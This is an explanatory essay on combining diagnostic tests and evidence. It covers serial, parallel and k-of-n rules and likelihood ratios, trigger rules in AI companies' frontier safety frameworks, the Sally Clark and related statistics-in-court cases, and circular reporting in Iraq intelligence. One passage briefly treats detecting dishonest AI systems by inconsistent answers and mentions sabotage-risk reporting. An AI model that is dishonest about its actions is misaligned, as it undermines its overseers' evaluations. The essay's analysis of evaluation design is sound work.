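*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, recommends starting with a very sensitive test and following it with a very specific one. Only people who test positive on the first need the second, so the second can be slower and more expensive. In the paper's example, test A is 95% sensitive and 85% specific, and test B is 80% sensitive. If 1% of a population is infected, about 16% of people test positive on A and go on to B. If the tests are independent, their combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, lower than either test's alone.

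A second test cannot recover the cases that a screen misses. If a cheap automated screen catches 80% of dangerous models, the whole process catches at most 80%, even if the second test is perfect. The screen therefore needs a low threshold for raising an alarm, and the second test has to filter out the resulting false positives.

Running B only after a positive result on A also distorts estimates of B's accuracy. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* warns that such estimates are generally biased unless the analyst corrects for the missing tests. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who saw only the systems A flagged would estimate B's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.45, when the true values are 0.80 and 0.90.

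### False alarms in a large suite

Under the parallel rule, each added test gives a safe system another chance to fail. If n independent tests each have a false-positive rate of F, a safe system passes all of them with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 20 tests with a rate of 5%, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the suite raises an alarm on 64% of safe systems. With 5 tests the alarm rate would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%.

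An alarm from the suite of 20 is weak evidence by itself. Even if the tests together detect every dangerous system, "at least one test was positive" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.6, which raises a 1% prior to 1.6%. A reader who knows how many tests were positive, and which ones, can often conclude much more.

Positive dependence reduces the number of safe systems that set off an alarm, because more of the false positives fall on the same systems. Suppose one safe system in ten has a harmless trait that makes it fail each test 32% of the time, and the others fail each test 2% of the time. The average is still 5% per test, but the 20 tests now raise an alarm on 40% of safe systems, instead of the 64% expected if the tests were independent.

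One remedy is to make every test stricter about what counts as a positive. If each of the 20 has a false-positive rate of 0.25%, the suite's rate can't exceed 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the tests depend on one another. But stricter tests are less sensitive, so the company might lose much of the added sensitivity it wanted from the parallel rule.

The serial rule has the opposite problem. If 20 independent tests each catch 95% of dangerous systems, only 36% of dangerous systems fail all 20. A company that acted only when a system failed every test would miss the other 64%.

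### Requiring k positives out of n

A compromise is to call the verdict positive when at least k of the n tests are positive. The parallel rule is the case k = 1 and the serial rule is the case k = n. If the tests are independent and each is positive with probability p, the probability of a positive verdict is:

P(at least k positives) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests from n. Setting p to the tests' sensitivity gives the verdict's sensitivity, and setting p to their false-positive rate gives the verdict's false-positive rate.

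For three tests like those in the invented example, the table below also includes a dependent case. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three tests agree, so the dependent figures are based on the further assumption that each system has its own probability of testing positive, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1).

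| Rule | Sensitivity if independent | Specificity if independent | Sensitivity at correlation 0.5 | Specificity at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| At least 1 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.912 | 0.827 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.972 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| All 3 | 0.512 | 0.999 | 0.672 | 0.962 |

With independent tests, the two-of-three rule beats a single test on both sensitivity and specificity. At a correlation of 0.5, running three tests under this rule is barely better than running one.

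In a larger suite, k-of-n rules can control false alarms well. If an alarm requires at least three positives from the 20 independent tests, the false-alarm rate falls from 64% to 7.5%. But this depends on the tests' errors being independent. In the example where one safe system in ten has the harmless trait, the three-positive rule raises an alarm on 10.4% of safe systems, and nearly all of those have the trait. Dependence between the tests therefore increases false alarms under this rule, although it reduces them under the parallel rule.

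### Ranking patterns by joint likelihood ratio

Counting positives treats all the tests as equally informative. Suppose test A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, and all three are conditionally independent. The two-of-three rule catches 74% of dangerous systems and flags 10% of safe ones. Using A alone would catch 80% and flag 2%. The two-of-three rule flags a system when only B and C are positive, even though the joint likelihood ratio is 0.82, which is slight evidence of safety. It also fails to flag a system when only A is positive, where the joint ratio is 13.

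A better rule uses the joint likelihood ratio of each pattern of results. Flagging a pattern adds its probability among dangerous systems to the rule's sensitivity, and its probability among safe systems to the false-positive rate. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore the sensitivity gained per unit of false-positive rate. A company should flag the pattern with the highest ratio, then the next highest, and so on until it reaches the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate. If it reaches that limit partway through a pattern, it can flag a random share of the systems that show it. Any rule that skips a pattern to flag one with a lower ratio could catch more dangerous systems at the same false-positive rate by flagging the skipped pattern instead.

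This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Combining several screening tests* applies it to cancer screening with several markers in blood or other samples. It shows that the best way to combine the markers, at every false-positive rate, is to rank patients by their probability of disease given all their results. When all patients have the same prior, this ranking is the same as ranking by the joint likelihood ratio.

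Serial and parallel rules are sometimes optimal too. For the original pair of equally accurate tests, the ranking is both positive, then one positive, then neither. The serial and parallel rules each cut that ranking at one point, so each is the best possible rule at its own false-alarm rate. The best place to cut depends on the prior and on the cost of each kind of mistake. To minimise the expected cost, a company should flag a system when:

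joint LR > [P(safe) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(dangerous) × cost of a miss]

Suppose the prior is 1% and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off for the likelihood ratio is then 99/20, or about 5. At a correlation of 0.5, two positives have a joint ratio of 13.1 and one positive has a ratio of 1.78. Only two positives exceed the cut-off, so the company should use the serial rule. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.99, which one positive also exceeds, so the company should use the parallel rule.

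No AND or OR rule can pick out only the cases in which the results disagree. In the earlier example of two questions about what a system did during a task, flagging inconsistent answers catches half the dishonest systems and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. An AND rule that flags systems answering "yes" both times catches a quarter of the dishonest ones and wrongly flags 45% of the honest ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

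The joint ratios are hard to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no tests have more than a million possible patterns of results, and no company has enough systems of known status to estimate a ratio for every pattern. If the company's assumptions are wrong about how the tests depend on one another, it may rank the patterns wrongly, and a simple rule could then do better. Simple rules are also easier to write down before testing and easier for outsiders to check afterwards. Medical researchers continue to study them for such practical reasons. For example, Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues (2003), in *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, developed methods for evaluating AND and OR combinations of two blood measurements.

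### Trigger rules in frontier safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks specifying which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Parts of these frameworks resemble serial and parallel rules, but the inputs are usually a company's judgments rather than test scores.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the closest to a serial process. Google DeepMind normally makes a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it starts with checks that take less work, such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It then applies an AND rule, under which a further full assessment is necessary only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes that this increase in capability could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

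The full assessment has its own stages. It includes "early warning evaluations" and an alert threshold set below the dangerous level of capability, which is sensible for a screen. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the dangerous level and what risk it poses. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk acceptable, the response "may include updating the alert threshold".

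Raising a threshold after a false alarm is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but it also makes the screen less sensitive for the next model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the 2026 version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

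OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses OR in several of its definitions. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is "either (leading indicator) a superhuman research-scientist agent OR (lagging indicator)" the cause of a dramatic speed-up, defined as a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A rule based only on the speed-up would respond months late, so an OR makes sense even though the two indicators will probably be strongly correlated.

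OpenAI tests its models with evaluations that it can run often, along with "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". This differs from a strictly serial process, in which a model gets a deeper test only after a positive screen. Regular deeper tests can reveal dangerous models that the screen missed. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them.

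OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 was serial in its timing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had. But by August OpenAI had already changed some of its safety practices, partly because of the initial finding. A company can take less burdensome precautions after a first alarm and save more burdensome ones for a confirmed result, so it doesn't have to choose a single rule for all of them.

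OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines OR and AND in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that (1) its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that (2) there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Condition 2 requires that (2a) Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate and that (2b) it be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research. The rule is therefore 1 OR (2a AND 2b).

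The words "or expect" allow a positive verdict before any model has tested positive, and this happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about the company's overall direction.

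Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Leaving room for judgment has some justification, since a fixed AND or OR rule ignores information that a good assessor could use. But nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of a rule whose inputs are judgments, and a company under commercial pressure could decide what counts as a positive after seeing the results.

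A company can also use a parallel rule, which requires safeguards whenever the company fails to rule out danger on any one of several tests. This rule triggers more often as danger becomes harder to rule out. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic had already committed to writing such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so a false negative on a test can no longer prevent the report for those models.

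## The Sally Clark case and multiplied probabilities in court

Courts also combine several pieces of evidence to reach a verdict, usually without assigning numbers to them. But at the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons, an expert witness presented a figure he had calculated by multiplying probabilities. Clark spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in January 2003.

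According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), Christopher Clark died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks. The pathologist, Alan Williams, put his death down to a lung infection. Harry Clark died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. Williams concluded that someone had shaken Harry, then reconsidered Christopher's death and decided it was unnatural too. In November 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of both murders by ten votes to two.

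### How the figure of 1 in 73 million arose

The prosecution argued, in part, that two natural deaths in one family would be an extraordinary coincidence. Its witness on this point, the paediatrician Roy Meadow, used a large British study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death). A baby's death counts as SIDS if it is sudden and remains unexplained after a thorough investigation.

The statistician Philip Dawid described the study in a report for Clark's appeal, *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*. The study covered about 470,000 births between 1993 and 1996 and found 363 SIDS deaths. The researchers compared 325 of these babies with four others each and identified three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. The Clarks had none of the three. For such families, the researchers estimated 0.117 SIDS deaths per 1,000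 births, or 1 in 8,543.

Dawid thought that even this figure was uncertain. The study didn't show how its researchers had calculated it, but by his rough reconstruction it could have been based on about four deaths. In that case, any rate from 0.04 to 0.32 per 1,000 would have been plausible.

Meadow told the jury to multiply 1 in 8,543 by itself, which gives about 1 in 73 million. He said that two such deaths would happen by chance about once a century in Britain. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National horse race four years running and winning every time. One of the study's editors testified that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. The judge told the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics, but the Court of Appeal suspected that the horse-racing comparison still had a major effect on the jury.

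### Why squaring was wrong

The chain rule multiplies the first baby's risk of dying of SIDS by the second baby's risk given that the first died of it. Squaring the first risk assumes that the two are equal. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody at the trial had justified this assumption, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

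Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, modelled how much dependence between deaths in a family the three known risk factors create by themselves. In their model, deaths in a family are independent given the number of risk factors. The risk ranges from 1 in 8,543 with no factors to 1 in 214 with all three. Only 1.7% of births are to families with all three, but those families account for about 11% of first SIDS deaths. A first death is therefore evidence that a family is at high risk. Averaged over families that have had one SIDS death, the chance of a second is 1 in 679, about twice the chance of a first.

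Meadow had already used the rate for families without these factors, so he can't be faulted for ignoring this source of dependence. Campbell and colleagues accept that squaring would be correct if the three factors were the only ones. But siblings probably share other risks that the study did not measure. In a Danish study of 2.7 million births, *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023) found that siblings of SIDS victims had 4.27 times the normal risk (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 8.53). Adjusting for the mother's age and education lowered the estimate only to 3.5. However, the result is based on eight deaths, and the researchers could not adjust for smoking or sleeping position.

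The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He quotes several SIDS specialists who thought that a first death did not raise the risk of a second, and adds that bereaved parents may take extra care with their next baby, which would lower the risk. He is right that whether such deaths are independent is a question for paediatric research, and that the studies point to a moderate increase in risk. But Meadow gave the jury no evidence for independence, and the study he relied on warned that its figures did not account for other factors that might run in families.

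### The prosecutor's fallacy

Multiplying Meadow's figure by 4.27 gives about 1 in 17 million, which a juror might find just as damning. The more serious error was to treat the figure as the probability that Clark was innocent. This error, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to mistake the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence.

People can make the same mistake with DNA evidence. Watkins's *Conviction by mathematical error?* cites a case in which the probability of a chance match was 1 in 20 million. In a country the size of the United Kingdom, the defendant or either of two unknown people could therefore have committed the crime. In the earlier invented AI example, a safe system fails all three independent tests only 0.1% of the time, but a system that has failed all three still has a 16% chance of being safe.

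A court that knows two babies in one family have died needs to compare the probability of two SIDS deaths with that of two murders, because both are very rare. Dawid made this comparison by applying Meadow's method to murder. Official figures for England and Wales recorded 14 murdered babies among 649,489 births in 1996. Squaring that rate gives a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders. By Meadow's method, double SIDS was about 29 times as likely as double murder.

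People can easily commit this fallacy even while warning against it. In its 2003 judgment, the Court of Appeal wrote that if one of the deaths was not SIDS, the chance that the other was SIDS was 1 in 8,543. But that is the chance that a baby in such a family will die of SIDS. The chance that a baby's sudden death was due to SIDS is far higher. In the study, 363 of 456 sudden unexpected deaths, or 80%, were classed as SIDS.

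### Double SIDS or double murder?

Ray Hill, a mathematician who campaigned to free Clark, tried to estimate both sides of the comparison. *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002) reports his early finding that siblings of SIDS victims were 10 to 22 times as likely as other babies to die the same way. Starting from a general rate of 1 in 1,303, Joyce put the chance of a second death at roughly 1 in 100 and the chance of two deaths at 1 in 130,000, which implied about five such families a year in England and Wales. A charity she cites in support heard of only one or two a year, so the multiplier was probably too high. Hill later lowered it to between 5 and 10.

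For murder, Hill started from about 30 infant homicides a year, or 1 in 21,700 births. He estimated the probability that a parent who had killed one baby would kill the next at 0.0078. The prior odds, before any medical evidence, are then:

double SIDS : double murder = [P(SIDS) / P(murder)] × [P(second SIDS | first) / P(second murder | first)]

Sesardic disputed both murder figures. He argued that some deaths recorded as SIDS are undetected murders. Because SIDS is much more common than recorded infant homicide, reclassifying 10% of SIDS deaths would more than double the murder rate. He also thought 0.0078 was far too low a probability of murder for a baby living with a parent who had already killed, and used 0.1 instead. The table combines these assumptions with three values for the repeat risk of SIDS.

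| Assumptions about murder | Second SIDS as likely as the first | Four times as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden murders, repeat probability 0.0078 | 1.6 to 1 for SIDS | 6.5 to 1 for SIDS | 16 to 1 for SIDS |
| 10% of SIDS are murders, repeat probability 0.0078 | 2 to 1 for murder | 2 to 1 for SIDS | 5 to 1 for SIDS |
| No hidden murders, repeat probability 0.1 | 7.9 to 1 for murder | 2 to 1 for murder | 1.3 to 1 for SIDS |
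| 10% of SIDS are murders, repeat probability 0.1 | 26 to 1 for murder | 6.5 to 1 for murder | 2.6 to 1 for murder |

The highest and lowest entries differ by a factor of more than 400. Much of the disagreement is about the repeat probability of murder, which nobody can measure directly because parents known to have killed one baby are rarely able to kill another. Sesardic took his 0.1 from Joyce's calculation, but she chose that number believing it almost certainly overstated how common double murder is.

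Studying families with repeated deaths has not settled the matter, because experts disagree about how to classify the deaths. The largest British study concluded that most second and third deaths were natural, according to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. The paediatrician Chris Bacon later classified 43% as natural, 43% as uncertain and the rest as probable homicides, and lawyers discussed his reading at Australia's 2019 Folbigg Inquiry.

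With prior odds this uncertain, the verdict had to depend on the medical evidence. Dawid illustrated how to include that evidence in the calculation, using numbers he stressed were made up. If the prior odds were 3 to 1 for SIDS, and the medical findings were five times as likely under murder, the posterior odds would be 5 to 3 for murder, a probability of 62.5%.

### Why the court quashed the convictions

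Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they found the rest of the evidence overwhelming. They also thought the exact figure unimportant, since the prosecution's broad point was that repeated SIDS deaths are very unusual. Dawid considered it entirely mistaken to dismiss the exact figure, because if double SIDS is ten times as likely, the odds in its favour are ten times as high.

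Newly discovered hospital records then showed that laboratories had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several samples from Harry's body, including the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams had known of the results since 1998 but had told neither side's lawyers. At the second appeal, one expert testified that an overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of death, and another disagreed. The judges found both experts impressive. They quashed the conviction for Harry's murder because the jury might have reached a different verdict if it had heard this evidence.

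The judges also quashed the conviction for Christopher's murder. They thought that the evidence about his death could not have justified a murder verdict by itself, so that verdict had depended on the jury's view of Harry's death.

The undisclosed medical evidence was therefore enough to decide the appeal. The court heard only brief argument on the statistics, but said that after a full hearing the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for quashing the convictions. The new evidence also exposed a weakness in the debate about SIDS and murder, because a calculation that compares only those two explanations leaves out death from an identifiable infection.

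### Overlapping traits and multiplied p-values

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction that had relied on multiplied probabilities. Witnesses had described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a Black man with a beard and a moustache, together in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor suggested a probability for each trait and multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million. He had no data for the probabilities, and some of the traits overlapped. He used 1 in 4 for a moustache and 1 in 10 for a beard, which makes 1 in 40 for both. If every bearded man also had a moustache, the correct figure would be 1 in 10.

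The court added that even if the 1 in 12 million figure were correct, it would not identify the culprits. Suppose there are 12 million couples, each with that chance of matching the description, and at least one couple matches. The probability that another couple also matches is above 40%.

The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, involved a different mistake. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for murdering patients, after a statistician testified that the probability that her presence at so many deaths and emergencies was due to chance was 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied p-values from three wards. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is involved. A product of p-values is not a p-value, even when the wards are independent. Three p-values of 0.1 multiply to 0.001, but chance alone produces a product that small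 about 3% of the time. Twenty wards with unremarkable p-values of 0.5 would give a product of about one in a million. An appeal court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

A valid way of merging p-values would have fixed the arithmetic but not the classification of the incidents. If investigators are more likely to call a death suspicious because a particular nurse was present, every ward's figure is biased in the same direction.

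### What courts and statisticians recommend

The Royal Statistical Society urged courts to let only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence. The Court of Appeal thought it would have been wisest to keep the 1 in 73 million figure from the jury. In *Cannings, R v* (2004), the same court overturned the convictions of another mother, Angela Cannings, three of whose four babies had died. It held that ruling out the known natural causes of several infant deaths does not prove that someone caused them deliberately.

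Lawyers can use the reasoning behind multiplied probabilities without giving any numbers. At the 2003 trial of Kathleen Folbigg, an Australian mother whose four children had died, the prosecutor gave the jury no probability but suggested that four natural deaths were rarer than one person being struck by lightning four times. An appeal court found that expert evidence about the rarity of such deaths did not involve the prosecutor's fallacy, partly because the experts had given no precise figures. The same court quashed her convictions in 2023.

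Forensic statisticians generally recommend using likelihood ratios and combining them by the chain rule when items of evidence are dependent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and the Law* section, which grew out of its work on the Clark case, has produced four guides for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists. One of them introduces Bayesian networks, which can be used to track these dependencies.

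A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows usually run from causes to their effects. Each item has a table giving its probability for every state of the items that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any combination of facts. The model by Campbell and colleagues has this form, with arrows from a family's risk factors to each baby's death. A network for the whole Clark case would also need an item for Williams's reliability, with arrows to the injuries he reported in both boys.

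English judges have been wary of Bayesian methods. In 1996 the Court of Appeal objected that explaining Bayes' theorem to jurors would draw them into needless complexity. *Bayes in the dock (again)* (telescoper, 2013), a post on a physicist's blog, discusses a report that the court had rejected Bayesian probability in legal cases. It also discusses an earlier case in which a judge objected to an argument about a match between a footprint and a suspect's shoe.

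One objection is that whoever builds the network has to guess many of the numbers in its tables. The dispute over repeat murder shows how much a single guess can matter, although a jury that weighs the same evidence by intuition is also guessing, and less visibly. A network at least lets the other side change a number and see whether the answer changes. The structure of the diagram is harder to challenge. Leaving out an arrow assumes independence, so an expert could draw two infant deaths with nothing connecting them and arrive at 1 in 73 million again.

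## Several reports that rest on one source

Circular reporting occurs when someone receives the same claim by several routes and mistakes the repetition for corroboration. It contributed to two well-documented intelligence errors about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the presidential commission that investigated the error, traces the change largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. That service passed his account to the US Defense Department, which sent out almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service refused to give the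 CIA direct access to him until March 2004.

The October estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball:

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had made them up |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
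| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Intelligence officers had judged him a fabricator by May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | The CIA found that he was not the direct source of the information |

Curveball's reports all came from one source, so counting them separately added no evidence. The other three sources were different people whose reports could have added evidence, but each turned out to be unreliable. Tracing reports to their origin prevents the repeated counting but doesn't fix the unreliability. The CIA found no link between Curveball and the exile group, so even a perfect record of who told what to whom would have shown several apparently separate sources in agreement.

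The Defense Department issued a notice in May 2002 that the defector was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The October estimate also included his information, citing a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector.

Analysts often could not tell from a series of CIA reports whether they came from one source or several. A senior CIA officer who heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other evidence supported the claim. The commission found that the CIA's operations directorate, where he worked, did not know how heavily the agency's analysts were relying on Curveball.

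Some of the other support was weaker than it looked. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 said that one reason to believe Curveball was that US contractors had confirmed or replicated his design. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports arms control expert Milton Leitenberg's finding that apparently nobody had produced anything beyond drawings. After the invasion, the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence for the mobile facilities. When shown photographs, Curveball said that some of the parts resembled those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

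Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. One analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. They moved away from that view because of Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry, similarly found that British assessors had treated the refugee's account with some caution until other human intelligence appeared to confirm it. Agreement between the two countries was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. The commission thought Western intelligence services had appeared unanimous partly because they shared so much information, often without revealing its sources.

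### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One included the purported verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. These documents could easily have passed for a second source.

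The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The text the CIA received in February 2002 contained the same errors, so the earlier reporting must have come from the forgeries too. Shared mistakes can help detect circular reporting, because independent accounts may agree on the truth but rarely make the same odd errors.

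After the forgery came to light, the Defense Intelligence Agency still told Pentagon officials that other corroborating information existed. It had two items. The first was a statement from a former prime minister of Niger, who said that he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. The second was a report that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin, but an American officer had already checked and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton. In June 2003 the CIA decided that the remaining evidence was insufficient.

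People disagree about whether the forgeries also discredit Britain's version of the claim. According to *The search for WMD*, a chapter of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, the Butler Review found credible intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger in 1999. doc.surf's *Butler Review* quotes the review's finding that the forged documents were not available to Britain when it made its assessment. If so, exposing the forgeries did not weaken the evidence for the British claim, and the Butler Review was right to treat the two separately.

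But a claim that doesn't rely on a particular bad source can still be wrong. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the government's position on its uranium evidence "very odd indeed". The Carnegie Endowment (2004) asked why the US administration had backed away from the claim in July 2003 if it had enough other evidence. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. This is fairly strong evidence against the British claim, since the group was looking for this kind of activity.

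### Tracing reports to their source

A Bayesian network like those in forensic work can show where each report came from. In the simplest case, a source A makes a claim about an event, and reports B and C repeat it:

event → A's claim → reports B and C

If B only repeats A, then once we know what A claimed, B's appearance depends on B's choice of what to repeat and no longer on the event. B is equally probable whether the claim is true or false:

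LR of B given A's claim = P(B | A's claim, true) / P(B | A's claim, false) = 1

The same goes for C and any other relays. If C also checked something, the graph needs a second arrow from the event to C, and C contributes the likelihood ratio of that check. The officer who visited the warehouse in Benin added evidence this way, though it counted against the claim.

The graph also helps when a source is discredited. Everything that depends only on that source should lose its weight at once, which did not happen with the defector. The Defense Department has since begun reissuing discredited sources' reports with the warning attached.

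### How the source's reliability limits the evidence

Suppose A claims that an AI system is dangerous. In this invented example, there is a 70% chance that A knows the truth and reports it, and a 30% chance that A is a fabricator who would call the system dangerous regardless. If the system is dangerous, A will certainly say so. If it is safe, A says it is dangerous 30% of the time. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.30, or 3.3, which raises a 10% prior probability of danger to 27%.

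A hundred relays leave the probability at 27%. Someone who mistook ten of them for independent reports would multiply ten ratios of 3.3 together and get a combined ratio of about 170,000.

If a source would make a claim with probability f even when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio of its report can't exceed 1/f. Raising a 10% prior to 90% takes a ratio of 81, so f would have to be below about 1.2%, no matter how many other reports repeat the source's claim.

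If the analyst sees only the relays, and they sometimes garble the message, a few extra relays help to establish what A said. Suppose each relay reports danger 90% of the time if A claimed it and 20% of the time if A did not, and the relays err independently. One report of danger has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, two together have a ratio of 3.0, and three have 3.25. Further reports push the ratio towards 3.3 but never past it.

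Other evidence can exceed the limit. In the table, C's test has the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the tests in the earlier examples, and its errors are independent of A's. The background check concerns only A's honesty. Truthful sources pass it 95% of the time and fabricators 20% of the time.

| Evidence | Joint LR | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim, with any number of relays | 3.3 | 27% |
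| A's claim, repeated by an independent source of equal reliability | 11.1 | 55% |
| A's claim, and C's own test is positive | 26.7 | 75% |
| A's claim, and C's own test is negative | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| A's claim, and A passes the background check | 12.1 | 57% |
| A's claim, and A fails the background check | 1.15 | 11% |

The background check provides no evidence about the system by itself, but passing it strengthens A's claim slightly more than a second source would. This is because A's claim of danger raises the probability that A is a fabricator from 30% to 81%, since danger is rare and fabricators always claim it. In such cases, an hour spent investigating the source may be more useful than an hour spent collecting more reports.

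### Does varied evidence confirm more?

The table seems to support what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. Osimani and Landes describe it in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* as the view that, other things being equal, evidence from independent lines of investigation confirms a hypothesis more than, for example, replications of similar studies. Some philosophers believed they had proved it, but Claveau and Grenier recount that Bovens and Hartmann published results in 2002 and 2003 showing that variety does not always increase confirmation.

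In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random. Consider a simplified version in which a source is reliable with probability q and otherwise gives a positive answer with probability a, choosing afresh each time. Two positive answers then have these likelihood ratios:

from one source: 1 + q / [(1 − q) × a²]

from two independent sources: (1 + q / [(1 − q) × a])²

If a source has a 10% chance of being reliable (q), and an unreliable source answers at random and gives a positive 20% of the time (a), two positive answers have a likelihood ratio of 3.8 when they come from one source and 2.4 when they come from two. The ratio is higher for one source because a source that answers at random would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second answer gives good reason to trust the first. When a is 20%, one source gives the higher ratio whenever q is below 37.5%.

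Claveau (2013) objected to treating unreliable sources as random and modelled them as systematically biased instead. In a simplified version of this model, an unreliable source gives the same answer every time, and that answer has a 20% chance of being positive. A second answer from the same source then adds no evidence, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.6. Two independent sources still give a ratio of 2.4, so they provide stronger evidence than two answers from one source.

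Claveau also found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2021), Landes replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that the counter-examples disappear under a more natural one. But in *Variety of Evidence* (2018), Landes had defined variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and found that the thesis holds in many models and fails in others.

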